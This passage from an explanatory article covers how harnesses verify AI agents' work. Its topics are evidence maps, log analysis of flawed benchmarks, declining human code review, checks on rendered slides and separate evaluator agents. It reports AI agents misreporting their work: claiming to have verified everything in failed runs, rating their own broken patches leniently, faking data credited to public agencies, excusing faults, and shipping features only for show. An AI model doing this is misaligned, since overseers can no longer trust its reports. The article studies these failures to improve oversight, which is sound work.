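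The results so far are two case studies with Codex and GPT-5.5. In one, the agent wrote a function that finds the shortest path through a series of points and added it to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The final diff shows one finished function, and the final report mentions one passing run. LEDGER shows both stages of the work and which test covered which behaviour.

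In the other case, the agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, and the map connected that failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the finished chart.

Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with these maps, or how often the links are correct. They warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete or wrong. A wrong "supports" link could do harm because a reviewer may trust a claim that appears to have evidence behind it.

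*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which each claim must come with the type of evidence and its exact location. A program retrieves the evidence from the original source and, for exact claims such as an amount of money, compares the values without using a model. If it can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and returns the reason. In one example, the program can't retrieve the source cited for a claim that an agent emailed a report, so it rejects the claim. A harness may do better to mark such a claim "not checked", since the email could exist even if the reference to it is wrong.

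Many claims in coding reports are exact enough to compare with a diff or log. A single log entry can show whether all 48 tests pass, for example, but not whether the code is now easier to maintain.

### What logs reveal that final scores hide

Logs can also show that the test or benchmark was flawed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of misleading scores. Some agents scored too well because they found the answers online, while others scored badly because a tool was broken or the grader was too strict. A score can also fail to reflect harm, as when customer-service agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount.

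The team's example is the airline part of tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service simulation that Advani used. They read logs from 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. After the team removed those tasks, the average share of tasks an agent would complete in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

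The team started with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Still, they checked each task by hand, and half is a large share. If the later version kept any of these errors, they could have caused some of the "failures" in Advani's data.

The logs also revealed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though their overall scores were roughly the same.

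To support this kind of analysis, a log needs to include the agent's actions, its instructions, the tools available to it and the conditions for stopping. It should also include the grader's input, rules and decision. The harness should therefore log every check by the completion gate, because someone may later need to find out why it accepted bad work.

Long logs are expensive to analyse, and Kirgis and colleagues used language models for much of the reading. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the original task. Advani's judges did little better than guessing, but they had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. A narrower question probably works better. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the model's answers against human labels on logs that weren't used to write the question.

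### The cost of reading

People review code more slowly than agents write it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months, and they had roughly done so by April 2026.

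By then, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, so most of the extra reviewing consisted of approvals without comment and automated reviews.

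*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers were less likely to review pull requests made with AI than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on those made with AI and to 46% on the others.

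The evidence is less clear on whether each piece of AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

In the company study, the revert rate (the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change) stayed flat or declined slightly as human review became rarer. This is the study's most reassuring result, and it is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if much more of the new code had been obviously broken.

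Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the total number of pull requests rose faster, so a smaller share was reverted. This doesn't show that the code was as good as before, because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers looked for such repairs in the two weeks after each AI-written pull request and found no clear excess, but they couldn't see whether a repair touched the same files. Neither measure covers outages, slow decline in the code, or faults that nobody has noticed.

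A count of reverts can miss a fault like the one in the refund diff. The diff produces no error and passes all its tests, so nobody would revert it until a customer asked about the missing money. By then, the fix might well be a new change, which wouldn't count as a revert.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. A person should review any change to code that moves money. Before the review, the harness can list unexpected files, changed tests, ignored errors and any claims by the agent that the log doesn't support. For the refund diff, the reviewer would then see eight changed lines, with a warning next to `pass`.

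## Checking slides as rendered images

A diff shows which words and coordinates an agent changed in a slide deck, but not what the slides look like. The agent usually builds the deck with a script that writes XML, a text format, into a PowerPoint file. The XML gives the size of a text box and the words inside it. The program that opens the file decides where each line breaks, as Wang, Chi and colleagues point out in *PPTBench* (2026). An agent that only writes the file never sees those line breaks, so it could report slide seven of the quarterly review as finished while two lines run off the bottom.

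### Errors that a valid file can hide

| Error | Why the file still opens | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Text runs past its box | The file holds the box and the words, but not the line breaks | Estimate the height of the text, then look at the image |
| Shapes overlap | Two shapes may share the same space | Compare coordinates, then look at the image to see whether the overlap does harm |
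| Content lies off the slide | Coordinates may exceed the slide's size | Compare coordinates with the slide's size |
| A picture is missing | A link may point to a file that exists only on the agent's machine | Follow every picture link, then look for empty frames |
| A font is missing | The program substitutes another font, often of a different width | Compare the fonts in the file with those on the reader's computer |
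| Text has too little contrast | Any color may sit on any other | Calculate the contrast on plain backgrounds, and look at the image where text lies over a photo |
| A chart disagrees with its data | The chart holds its own copy of the numbers | Compare that copy with the original spreadsheet |

Scripts can do much of this checking efficiently, but some cases are difficult for them. *Talk to Your Slides* (2025) describes a text box inside a parallelogram. To detect an overflow from the XML, a script would have to calculate the slanted edges and compare them with the position of the text, whereas the overflow is obvious in a rendered image.

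### A box that is half an inch too short

Suppose the agent puts 140 characters of 18-point text into a box 4 inches wide and 1 inch high. An inch is 72 points, so the box measures 288 by 72 points. An average character is about 9 points wide, and each line is 21.6 points high.

```
Characters per line:  288 / 9     = 32
Lines that fit:       72 / 21.6   = 3.3, so 3
Lines needed:         140 / 32    = 4.4, so 5
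Height needed:        5 × 21.6    = 108 points
Overflow:             108 - 72    = 36 points, or half an inch
```

The file opens without an error, but if the text box sits at the bottom of the slide, the reader can't see most of the last two lines.

The calculation assumes that a character is on average half as wide as the font size, that line spacing is 1.2 times the font size, that the text starts at the top of a box with no inner margins, and that the program doesn't shrink the text to fit. Real lines break between words, so they hold slightly fewer characters. With PowerPoint's usual margins, a line holds 30 characters, and the text still needs five lines and ends 0.55 inches below the box. A narrower font would help a little, but the text fits in three lines only if the average character is about 6 points wide.

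A script can run this estimate on every text box in about a second. The estimate is rough, so it is worth checking the image when a box comes out nearly full.

### From the file to a checked page

1. Build the deck and fix any errors that the script or the file format raises. *SeaSlides* (2026) orders its checks by cost, with build errors first, then scripts, then visual review, and each stage starts only when the one before it has passed. This avoids paying a vision model (a model that can read images) to look at a page with a known fault.
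2. Convert every slide to an image with the program that the reader will use. If the conversion fails, mark the visual criteria "not checked".
3. Run the geometric checks: estimated text height, overlaps and content off the slide.
4. Have a vision model inspect each page against a written list of defects. The prompt in *AeSlides* (2026), for example, lists distorted proportions, excessive empty space, colliding elements and a lopsided layout, and tells the model to flag only obvious problems. For the quarterly review, the list should also include cut-off text, missing pictures and poor contrast.
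5. Repair one defect at a time and render the slide after each change.
6. Render every page again at the end, including those that nobody meant to change, because an edit to a shared template or script can move text anywhere in the deck.

The program used in step 2 can itself change the slides. Kim, Jung and Choo (*EditPPT*, 2026) opened and saved 28 PowerPoint decks in other programs without editing anything. In the median deck, LibreOffice, a free office suite, changed 4.5% of the shapes. Google Slides changed 19.4%, mostly by substituting fonts, turning charts into pictures and dropping equations, and it couldn't process nine of the decks. A harness on a Linux server will often use LibreOffice because PowerPoint doesn't run there. LibreOffice's images are still worth checking, but if the readers use PowerPoint, somebody should also open the final deck in PowerPoint.

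*ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that illustrates why step 5 limits the agent to one defect at a time. A slide began with three serious layout errors, and one agent saw the result of its edits only at the end of each round. It raised a callout, which covered the chart. It enlarged the chart, which ran off the slide. It then added a row of figures that collided with the bullet points, leaving the slide with five errors. Another agent, starting from the same slide, received measurements of the page after every edit. It also pushed the chart off the slide, but undid the change immediately and finished with no layout errors.

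### Image size and earlier versions

The vision model needs an image large enough to read. A standard widescreen slide is 13.33 inches wide, so at 1280 by 720 pixels, the size that Tian and colleagues used, 18-point text is 24 pixels high. A contact sheet puts many slides into one image. With four slides side by side at the same total width, that text shrinks to 6 pixels, and a model will probably miss a cut-off line. Single pages therefore seem safer for finding defects, though this is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment. A contact sheet is still useful for checking whether titles change position between slides or one slide's colors differ from the rest.

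Kim and colleagues rendered slides at 960 by 540 pixels, so one point in the file equals one pixel in the image. This makes the image easy to compare with the file's coordinates, but a 10-point footnote is only 10 pixels high. Adding enlarged crops of the footer and page number takes little extra work.

If an earlier version of the deck exists, the harness can compare the two images of each slide pixel by pixel. Kim and colleagues did this for 3,615 slides that their system had edited, and 466 looked the same as before, so nobody had to inspect those for new defects. The comparison also reveals changes to slides that the user wanted left alone. The same program should render both versions, or the harness will report substituted fonts as edits. The comparison can't reveal defects that were already there before the edit, as was the case for five of the 121 defective slides in that study.

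### Experiments with rendered feedback

In January 2025, early slide agents were already producing valid files with visible faults. *PPTAgent* (2025) reports that more than 95% of its runs produced a presentation, but some slides had overlapping elements, which it links to the agent's limited use of visual information.

In *AutoPresent*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried giving the model that information. GPT-4o first wrote a program that built a slide. It then received the user's instruction, its program and an image of the slide, and wrote a new program. The scores are out of 100.

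| Instructions | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with pictures supplied | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.1 |
| Detailed, without pictures | 56.3 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Short | 58.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 61.4 |

Three rounds added only two or three points, and most of the gain usually came early. The table has no row for a model that revised its program without seeing the slide, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt alone.

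*DeepPresenter* (2026) compares an agent that can inspect its rendered slides with one that can review them only in their form before rendering. Without the rendered images, the score fell from 4.44 to 4.32 with Gemini 3 Pro and from 4.19 to 3.82 with a much smaller model, which evidently benefited more from the images.

In a more detailed test, Tian and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn 100 research papers into slide decks, three times each. Every version of the agent started from the same drafts. A vision model counted a slide as clean if it had no cut-off text, harmful overlaps, content off the slide or badly cropped pictures. Another check measured content by using each deck to answer 20 multiple-choice questions about the paper.

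| Feedback to the agent | Clean slides | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 64.1% | 80.4% |
| Written critique without images, once per round | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| Critique of screenshots, once per round | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Measurements of the rendered page after each edit | 80.2% | 78.5% |
| Measurements after each edit, and a critic for the whole deck | 91.5% | 88.6% |

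Critique based on the rendered page raised the share of clean slides by about ten percentage points over critique based on text alone. The measurements, which only list the elements that overflow or overlap and their positions, worked as well as the screenshots. Tian and colleagues left screenshots out of this step because they often led the agent to hallucinate. The critic for the whole deck does use images, but on its own it left only 60.8% of slides clean, fewer than in the first draft. Access to images isn't enough if the agent doesn't also learn how each edit changed the layout.

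Most of these tests used HTML slides. In a smaller test with PowerPoint files and LibreOffice, the full system raised the share of clean slides from 58% to 82%. The full system costs $1.74 per deck, 14.5 times as much as *DeepPresenter*, and takes about an hour. Extra spending doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because *DeepPresenter* reached only 78.0% with a similar budget. A version that passed the routine work to a smaller model cost $0.28 and reached 89.8%.

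The same team built the system and the benchmark, and both check for much the same defects, which favours the system. In a blind comparison, people preferred its decks to those of *DeepPresenter* in 33 of 45 cases, so its advantage probably isn't just an artefact of the scoring. A builder who copies the design should change the final check so that a deck passes only if it has no layout errors. The current check accepts a deck that has no more errors than the draft had, so a draft with three errors can still have three when it passes.

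Wang and colleagues had ten models rebuild 500 scientific diagrams as editable slides, in 36 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. The agents were free to inspect their work. Most files were valid, but only 31.7% of the 18,000 slides passed the checks on meaning and legibility. Among those that passed, unexpected line wrapping lowered scores more than any other defect.

Combinations that inspected their slides more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.88, compared with only 0.26 for the number of revisions. This suggests that inspecting slides matters more than revising them, but doesn't prove it, because higher reasoning effort increases both inspection and general quality. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna inspected their slides about equally often, but Sol scored 49 and Luna scored 31.

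Seeing the rendered output also helps agents with work other than slides, but less. *Coding with Eyes* (2026) tested agents that write software with graphical interfaces. Letting the agent see the screen while it searched for bugs raised the share of solved tasks from 24.8% to 27.6%, but also showing the screenshot to the part that fixed the bugs added only 0.65 points. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), a GPT-6 Astra agent that drew pictures with code passed 83.0% of structural checks without seeing the canvas and 85.6% when it could see it. Slides may benefit more than drawings because drawing code sets the position of nearly everything, while slide text wraps in ways the agent has to guess.

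*SlideLab* (2026) stops after three rounds, which seems sensible. More checking can make slides worse. When Tian and colleagues ran all 237 of their checks in every round instead of three to five, 62.8% of the slides were clean, slightly below the share for the unrepaired drafts. The critic kept finding new style issues, and the resulting edits broke the layout. The harness should keep the best version so far and report the slide as failed if a serious defect remains after the last round.

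### How reliable vision models are as checkers

Tian and colleagues tested their vision model on 150 slides that two people outside the team had labelled. It caught 86% of the defective slides and correctly passed 92% of the clean ones. It was best at spotting content off the slide (89%) and worst at overlaps (78%).

Those rates look better for a rough draft than for a repaired one. If 36 of 100 slides have a defect, the model will flag about 31 of them, along with 5 clean slides. Once repairs have cut the number of defective slides to 9, it will flag about 8 of them and 7 clean ones, so nearly half of its flags will be false, and an agent that acts on all of them will change slides that were fine.

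*SlideLab* argues that simple scripts can't reliably detect overflow or overlap. This seems too pessimistic for HTML slides, because in Tian's study browser measurements agreed with the vision model on 92% of slides. But the browser reports where the text ended up, and a PowerPoint file doesn't contain that information.

Kim and colleagues studied the defects that agents introduce when they edit existing decks. With visual checks turned off, their system left a new serious defect on 116 (3.7%) of 3,149 slides whose appearance had changed. They showed 88 of these slides to two outside raters, mixed with 30 clean ones. One rater confirmed 50 of the defects and flagged one clean slide, while the other confirmed 66 and flagged two. The model gpt-6-luna flagged 69 of the same 88, so it did about as well as the better rater. Many of the disputed defects involved a page number, footer or web address.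 Such defects are easy to miss, and some readers don't mind them.

Finding a defect is easier than repairing it. Kim's team also trained a small vision model to propose repairs and described 40 of its repairs. They chose cases with clearly visible results, so the counts here aren't success rates. On 37 slides with a real defect, the repair removed the defect 20 times, reduced it 6 times and failed 11 times, once making the slide worse. The other three slides had no defect, and the repair damaged two of them. Every repair either shrank the text or moved or resized a shape. For black text on a dark box, the model shrank the font, but the slide needed a different text color.

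In the diagram study, a vision model decided whether each rebuilt slide was acceptable. Wang and colleagues compared 200 of its decisions with the majority view of three people, and the two matched in 86.5% of cases. The model accepted 12 of the 132 slides that the majority had rejected, and rejected 15 of the 68 that the majority had accepted. The three people were unanimous in only 81.5% of cases, so part of the disagreement comes from unclear cases rather than from the model misreading the images.

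Scores for general quality are less dependable. In *PresentBench* (2026), people ranked decks from five slide generators, and the researchers measured how well automatic rankings agreed with the human rankings, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). A vision model that gave each deck a mark from 1 to 5 reached 0.30, and one that ranked the five decks directly reached 0.26. Agreement between people was 0.66. The benchmark's own detailed checklist did significantly better than either vision-model method.

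*InfoVis* (2026) found much closer agreement, 0.70, between GPT-4.1 and experts. The model judged single slide images on one quality at a time, and pairs of experts had agreed on each ranking beforehand, which removes some of the noise. Together, these results favor narrow questions, so a harness should ask whether any text on slide seven is cut off rather than whether the deck looks professional.

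### Checking the figures and sources

A slide can pass every visual check and still contain wrong numbers. Suppose slide four of the quarterly review says "$4.2 million, up 12%" above a bar chart. The company's spreadsheet has $4.05 million for this quarter and $3.75 million for the last, a rise of 8%. Looking at the image alone won't reveal the error. *Slide2PPT* (2026) likewise warns that an editable chart can contain incorrect values.

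Such errors aren't rare. Before their main experiments, Tian and colleagues sorted 264 failures from early runs by hand. About 27% concerned layout, but 18% were wrong facts or claims that the source didn't support, and 20% were missing content. Their quiz about each paper can detect missing content, but it can easily fail to detect an invented claim that no question covers.

The harness can check the numbers against the agent's list of sources, as it does for exact claims in a coding report. For slides, it also has to repeat any calculation and check the numbers stored in the chart.

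```
Slide 4  "$4.2 million"   sales.xlsx, Q3!B7          4.05 million    FAIL
Slide 4  "up 12%"         Q3!B7 against Q2!B7        8%              FAIL
Slide 4  bar for Q3       chart data against Q3!B7   4.2, not 4.05   FAIL
Slide 6  "40 new stores"  annual-report.pdf, p. 12   file not found  NOT CHECKED
```

The comparison needs a rounding rule so that 4.2 can match 4.18. A chart that is only a picture has no stored numbers to read, so the harness should request the data and code that produced it.

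The harness should also search the slides for numbers and list any that have no source. Otherwise an agent could pass by leaving doubtful numbers off its own list. For a claim in words, such as "customers left because of the price increase", a script can confirm that the cited passage exists, but a person or an evaluator has to decide whether it supports the claim.

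## Having a second agent check the work

A script can compare a figure on a slide with a spreadsheet, but it can't judge whether a cited passage supports a claim or whether a web application is usable. A person or a model has to make those judgments. The agent that did the work is the easiest to ask because it already has everything in its context, but it tends to approve its own work.

### How agents grade their own work

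In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 63 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4 in a harness called openJiuwen, and failed 45. The agent couldn't see the benchmark's acceptance criteria, so it had to devise its own checks. In 35 of the failed runs, it wrote a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these 35 runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy during its own checks and explained it away, for example by blaming its test program.

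In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much the setting of a review matters. They asked models to write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The model gave its rating in the same message as the patch, in its next message, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared to come from the user. They used the project's tests to determine which patches worked.

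The ratings reached an AUROC of 0.99, almost a perfect score, when the review took place in a new conversation. The AUROC was 0.92 when the review came in the next message and 0.89 when it came in the same message as the patch. The main change was that the models rated broken patches more generously, while their ratings of working patches rose much less. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias came from the patch's position in the conversation, so a harness can avoid much of it by moving the review to a new conversation.

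The models date from 2025 or earlier. The 0.99 is also far above what Advani's judges achieved with customer-service transcripts, so the drop is more informative than the absolute score. AUROC measures only whether the ratings are in the right order. A reviewer that gives every broken patch a 7 and every working patch a 9 has a perfect AUROC, but will approve them all if the pass mark is 6.

### What changes with a second agent

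The second agent can run on the same model as the first, but it starts with an empty context, so it hasn't read the first agent's arguments for why the work should be fine. *Define outcomes* gives this as the reason the grader in Anthropic's hosted service has its own context window. The second agent's instructions are also to look for faults rather than finish the task, and it can have different tools and permissions. For the refund endpoint, it might have access to the provider's trial environment but no permission to edit the code.

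Using a separate agent to check the work doesn't give the model new knowledge. If the agent that wrote the refund code assumed that the provider takes dollars, an evaluator on the same model may well make the same assumption. Using a different model can help. In *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026), one agent installed and configured software for a benchmark, and another audited the result. For ten applications, the paper compared an auditor on the same model with an auditor on a different one. Both found all the critical problems, but the auditor on the different model found 2.1 more issues per application on average, mostly of low or moderate severity.

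One of the ten was OpenELIS, a program for medical laboratories. The auditor on the same model accepted the patient data as realistic. The auditor on a different model opened the script that had loaded the data and found that the agent had typed in the values itself, although comments in the script credited public health agencies. The first auditor could have read the same script, so better instructions might have led it to the same discovery.

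### Anthropic's experiment of March 2026

Anthropic published an engineer's account of a harness with three agents, which built whole web applications from a request of one to four sentences.

1. **Planner.** This agent expands the request into a product specification. The engineer told it to be ambitious but to leave out technical details, because a mistake there would spread to everything built later.
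2. **Generator.** This agent writes the application in sprints, one feature at a time, and reviews its own work before handing it over.
3. **Evaluator.** This agent operates the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It clicks through the pages as a user would, and also tests the server's responses and the contents of the database.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. In one project, the contract for the third sprint, which covered a level editor for games, had 27 criteria.

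The evaluator then graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a minimum score, and a sprint that scored below any minimum went back to the generator with a description of the faults. Averaging the scores would have been less strict, because a sprint in which nothing worked could score 2 for functionality and 9 for everything else and still average more than 7.

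The engineer tested the harness and a single agent with the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* lists the time and cost of the two runs. A later run, with Opus 4.6 and a simpler harness, produced a music program.

| Run | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Editors opened, but characters in the game ignored the controls |
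| Game maker, full harness | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with faults |
| Music program, simpler harness | about 4 hours | $124 | Could produce a short song, with faults |

The planner turned the sentence about games into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The finished program had better editors than the single agent's version, and the engineer could move a character and play. But the character sank into a platform after a jump, and one level had a wall too high to get over.

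*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* describes two of the faults the evaluator found in the experiment, either of which a reviewer could easily miss in a diff. In the first, a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user began and ended the drag. The code had a function to fill the whole rectangle, but dragging the mouse didn't trigger it. In the second, the server's web address for reordering animation frames was listed after a more general address that expected a frame number, so the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a number and the request failed.

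These are single runs, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. Besides the evaluator, the harness run had a planner, a much longer specification and a guide to visual design, and it cost 22 times as much. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. A useful comparison would have been to spend the same $200 on a single agent, with a fresh session every so often to try the game and fix what didn't work.

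An earlier part of the work shows that written criteria can help on their own. The engineer gave the same four criteria to a generator that designed web pages and an evaluator that graded them over 5 to 15 rounds. The first designs, made before any feedback, were already better than those from a plain request. Scores then generally rose, but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so saving earlier versions is worthwhile here too.

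### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

The first evaluators found real faults, but then reasoned that the faults weren't serious and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed problems in unusual cases. Anthropic's engineer concludes that a separate evaluator is still lenient towards a model's work, but that making it sceptical is much easier than making the generator critical of itself.

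He tuned the evaluator over several rounds by reading its logs, looking for judgments he disagreed with, and changing its prompt to address them. For the web designs, he also gave it examples of graded pages with detailed score breakdowns, which kept its marks from drifting between rounds. After the tuning, it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tried.

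Tuning this way teaches the evaluator one person's standards. That suits visual design, where someone has to judge by taste. But if the same person then judges whether the harness works, the evaluator has an unfair advantage. A fairer test would use applications left out of the tuning and judges who don't know which harness built each one.

### Removing parts for Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the engineer looked for parts of the harness that the new model no longer needed. He removed the sprints, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. He kept the planner, because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

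He also kept the evaluator, but it now tested the application at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. He found it an unnecessary expense for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability.

The music program belonged to the second kind. The generator had tested its work before handing it over, yet the evaluator found that several central features were only for show:

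- Users couldn't move clips along the timeline.
- The instruments had no control panels.
- The effects had no visual editors.

After the generator's next round of work, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound, that users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging, and that the effects still had only numeric sliders.

All of this was missing from a program that looked finished, and an evaluator that read only the generator's report might have accepted it. The engineer doesn't describe a single-agent run of the music program, so we don't know how much worse the result would have been with one agent. The evaluator couldn't hear the music, so the sound quality should count as "not checked".

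### Repeated sessions and independent audits

A simpler way to get a second look is to run the same agent again with a restart script or a hook, an approach Anthropic calls the "Ralph Wiggum" method. If each round starts a new session with the original request and the current files, the agent can look for what is still missing without seeing its earlier reasoning.

This should catch features that nobody has started, but the worker still decides whether its own work is good. If the sessions share a checklist and tick the items themselves, one false tick can hide a missing feature from every later session. The loop also has no natural end, because an agent told to look for something missing will usually find something. The builder therefore has to set a limit or supply a separate test for whether the work is done.

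In August 2026, DeepSeek published an open-source harness with this kind of loop. *Bounded Loops* reports that the harness passes a fixed objective to a series of fresh workers, up to a set number of rounds. According to the harness's documentation, completion is "worker self-declaration", and no independent evaluator decides whether the objective is complete. The harness accepts a completion claim only from the current round of the current version of the goal, or with input from a person. This stops an outdated session from closing the job, but the claim can still be false.

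*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the worker can't mark anything as complete. A manager agent keeps a record of what the task requires and what has been done. It has no access to the computer, so it can't do or inspect the work. In each round, the manager writes one subtask with acceptance criteria, and a worker carries it out in a fresh context. An auditor then inspects the files, screens or running programs. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has found evidence for it.

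The auditor has read-only access, and the harness monitors the workspace during the audit. If the auditor changes anything that matters to the task, its report no longer counts as evidence of completion. Without this rule, an auditor might repair a fault without reporting it and then certify its own repair.

Using the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, Claude Code alone completed 51.8% of the 114 tasks in WeaveBench, which combine graphical programs with the command line. Adding the manager and auditor raised this to 80.7%, a gain of 33 tasks, and raised the share completed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 69.7% to 77.2%. In a looser comparison that used Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 desktop tasks, the number completed rose from 7 to 12.

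The full system used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench, which may explain part of its gain there. On Terminal-Bench it used 24% fewer, so extra tokens can't explain that gain. The auditor used 19% to 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. Ma and colleagues added the manager, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so these results don't show how much the auditor contributed.

In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a document needed consistent heading styles. The single agent edited the file's code directly and stopped when the headings looked right. It scored zero because the task required it to apply the styles in LibreOffice. In the run with an auditor, the worker used LibreOffice, and the auditor then confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file. The auditor only confirmed work that was already correct, though Ma and colleagues present this as a success for auditing.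 The scores differed because the worker used a different method, and inspecting the headings in the finished file wouldn't show which method it had used.

### Checks by the worker itself

Agents may still benefit from checking their own work. Aggarwal and colleagues analysed about 3,000 runs in which Gemini 3 Flash operated desktop and mobile software. In 91% of the successful runs and 70% of the failed ones, the agent went back to inspect its work after making changes.

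The model passed 22.6% of the test tasks. If that rate holds for the runs in this analysis, about 28% of the runs with such a check succeeded, compared with about 8% of those without one. So if a harness accepted every run in which the agent had checked its work, nearly three-quarters of the accepted runs would be failures.

The checking may not have caused the success. In the failed runs, agents spent 78% of their steps repeating actions that had no effect, compared with 39% in the successful runs. An agent that is stuck on a menu may never produce anything to check. Testing the cause would require running the same tasks with and without an instruction to check.

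The agents that set up software for Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark often stopped early, used placeholder data or never ran the result. Whenever an agent stopped, the harness prompted it to reread the guidelines and checklists and complete whatever it had skipped. The researchers report that this fixed many omissions, but they give no figure. A reminder like this is easy to add, so it makes sense to try it before adding an evaluator.

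They also tried a separate auditor on 200 long tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash declared a task finished, the auditor looked at the screenshots from the run and either agreed or explained what was missing. The pass rate rose from 11.5% to 14.0%, a gain of five tasks that could easily be chance. The auditor saw only screenshots, which may have limited what it could find.

### What to give the evaluator

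The systems in this section differ in how much of the worker's account the evaluator gets.

| Evaluator | What it receives | What the harness withholds | How it inspects the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of Ma and colleagues | The subtask, its criteria and the worker's report | The worker's steps and reasoning | Looks at the screen, files, logs and programs, without changing them |
| Grader in Anthropic's hosted service | The rubric and the finished work | The writer's reasoning | Uses the same tools as the writer |
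| Auditor of Aggarwal and colleagues | Every screenshot from the run | The worker's reasoning | Reads the screenshots |

All three withhold the worker's reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues withheld it because they found it biased the auditor, and Advani's best judge was one that didn't see the agent's closing message. Ma and colleagues do pass on the worker's report, but only to help the auditor find the right files. A harness can instead list the changed files and the address of the running application, without passing on the worker's claims. The worker's summary also needs checking, and the harness can compare it with the evaluator's verdicts once those are final.

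Nowicki and Bhat (2026) warn in *Outcomes*, a guide to Anthropic's grader, that graders approve everything by default. If the rubric (the written criteria for the grader) requires a research brief to cover a topic, the grader can find a paragraph on the topic and pass the brief without opening a source. The rubric should instead specify what evidence the grader must produce for each verdict.

Their example is a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The writer had to cover seven topics, including demand charges (fees for peak electricity use) and the finances of a named operator. The rubric was much more specific, requiring a figure for demand charges and a profit or loss taken from the operator's own annual or quarterly filing. The grader also had to open every cited page, search for the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim.

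The grader rejected the first draft because it had no figure for demand charges and cited a news article for the operator's loss. The second draft cited a document on the regulator's website, but the grader recognised the document as a press release filed there and rejected that draft too. It accepted the third draft, and the whole job took 13 minutes.

The grader seems to have overlooked the filing's date, though. The rubric required the operator's most recent filing, and the accepted brief gives the loss for 2024. The run took place in May 2026, and companies listed in the United States report every quarter, so a newer filing almost certainly existed. In its final verdict, the grader mentions the type of filing but not whether it was the latest. The rubric combined the operator, figure, date and document type in one criterion, and a separate criterion for the date would have been harder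 to overlook.

Splitting criteria this way has some experimental support. Aggarwal and colleagues compared three automatic graders with human judgments on 60 runs. A model that answered a checklist of small questions agreed with the human judgments in 93.3% of cases, compared with 81.7% for a model that gave one overall verdict and 43.3% for scripts written by a model. The scripts' agreement was low mostly because they couldn't read the files correctly. The checklist grader also had correct answers taken from the setup files, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference.

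Nowicki and Bhat recommend specifying what counts as proof rather than which command to run, because the check may be skipped without warning if the command isn't available. They also recommend ruling out likely shortcuts. For instance, their grader isn't allowed to accept a copy of a page when the cited address doesn't work. The rubric should also list what to ignore, or the grader may keep sending work back over style.

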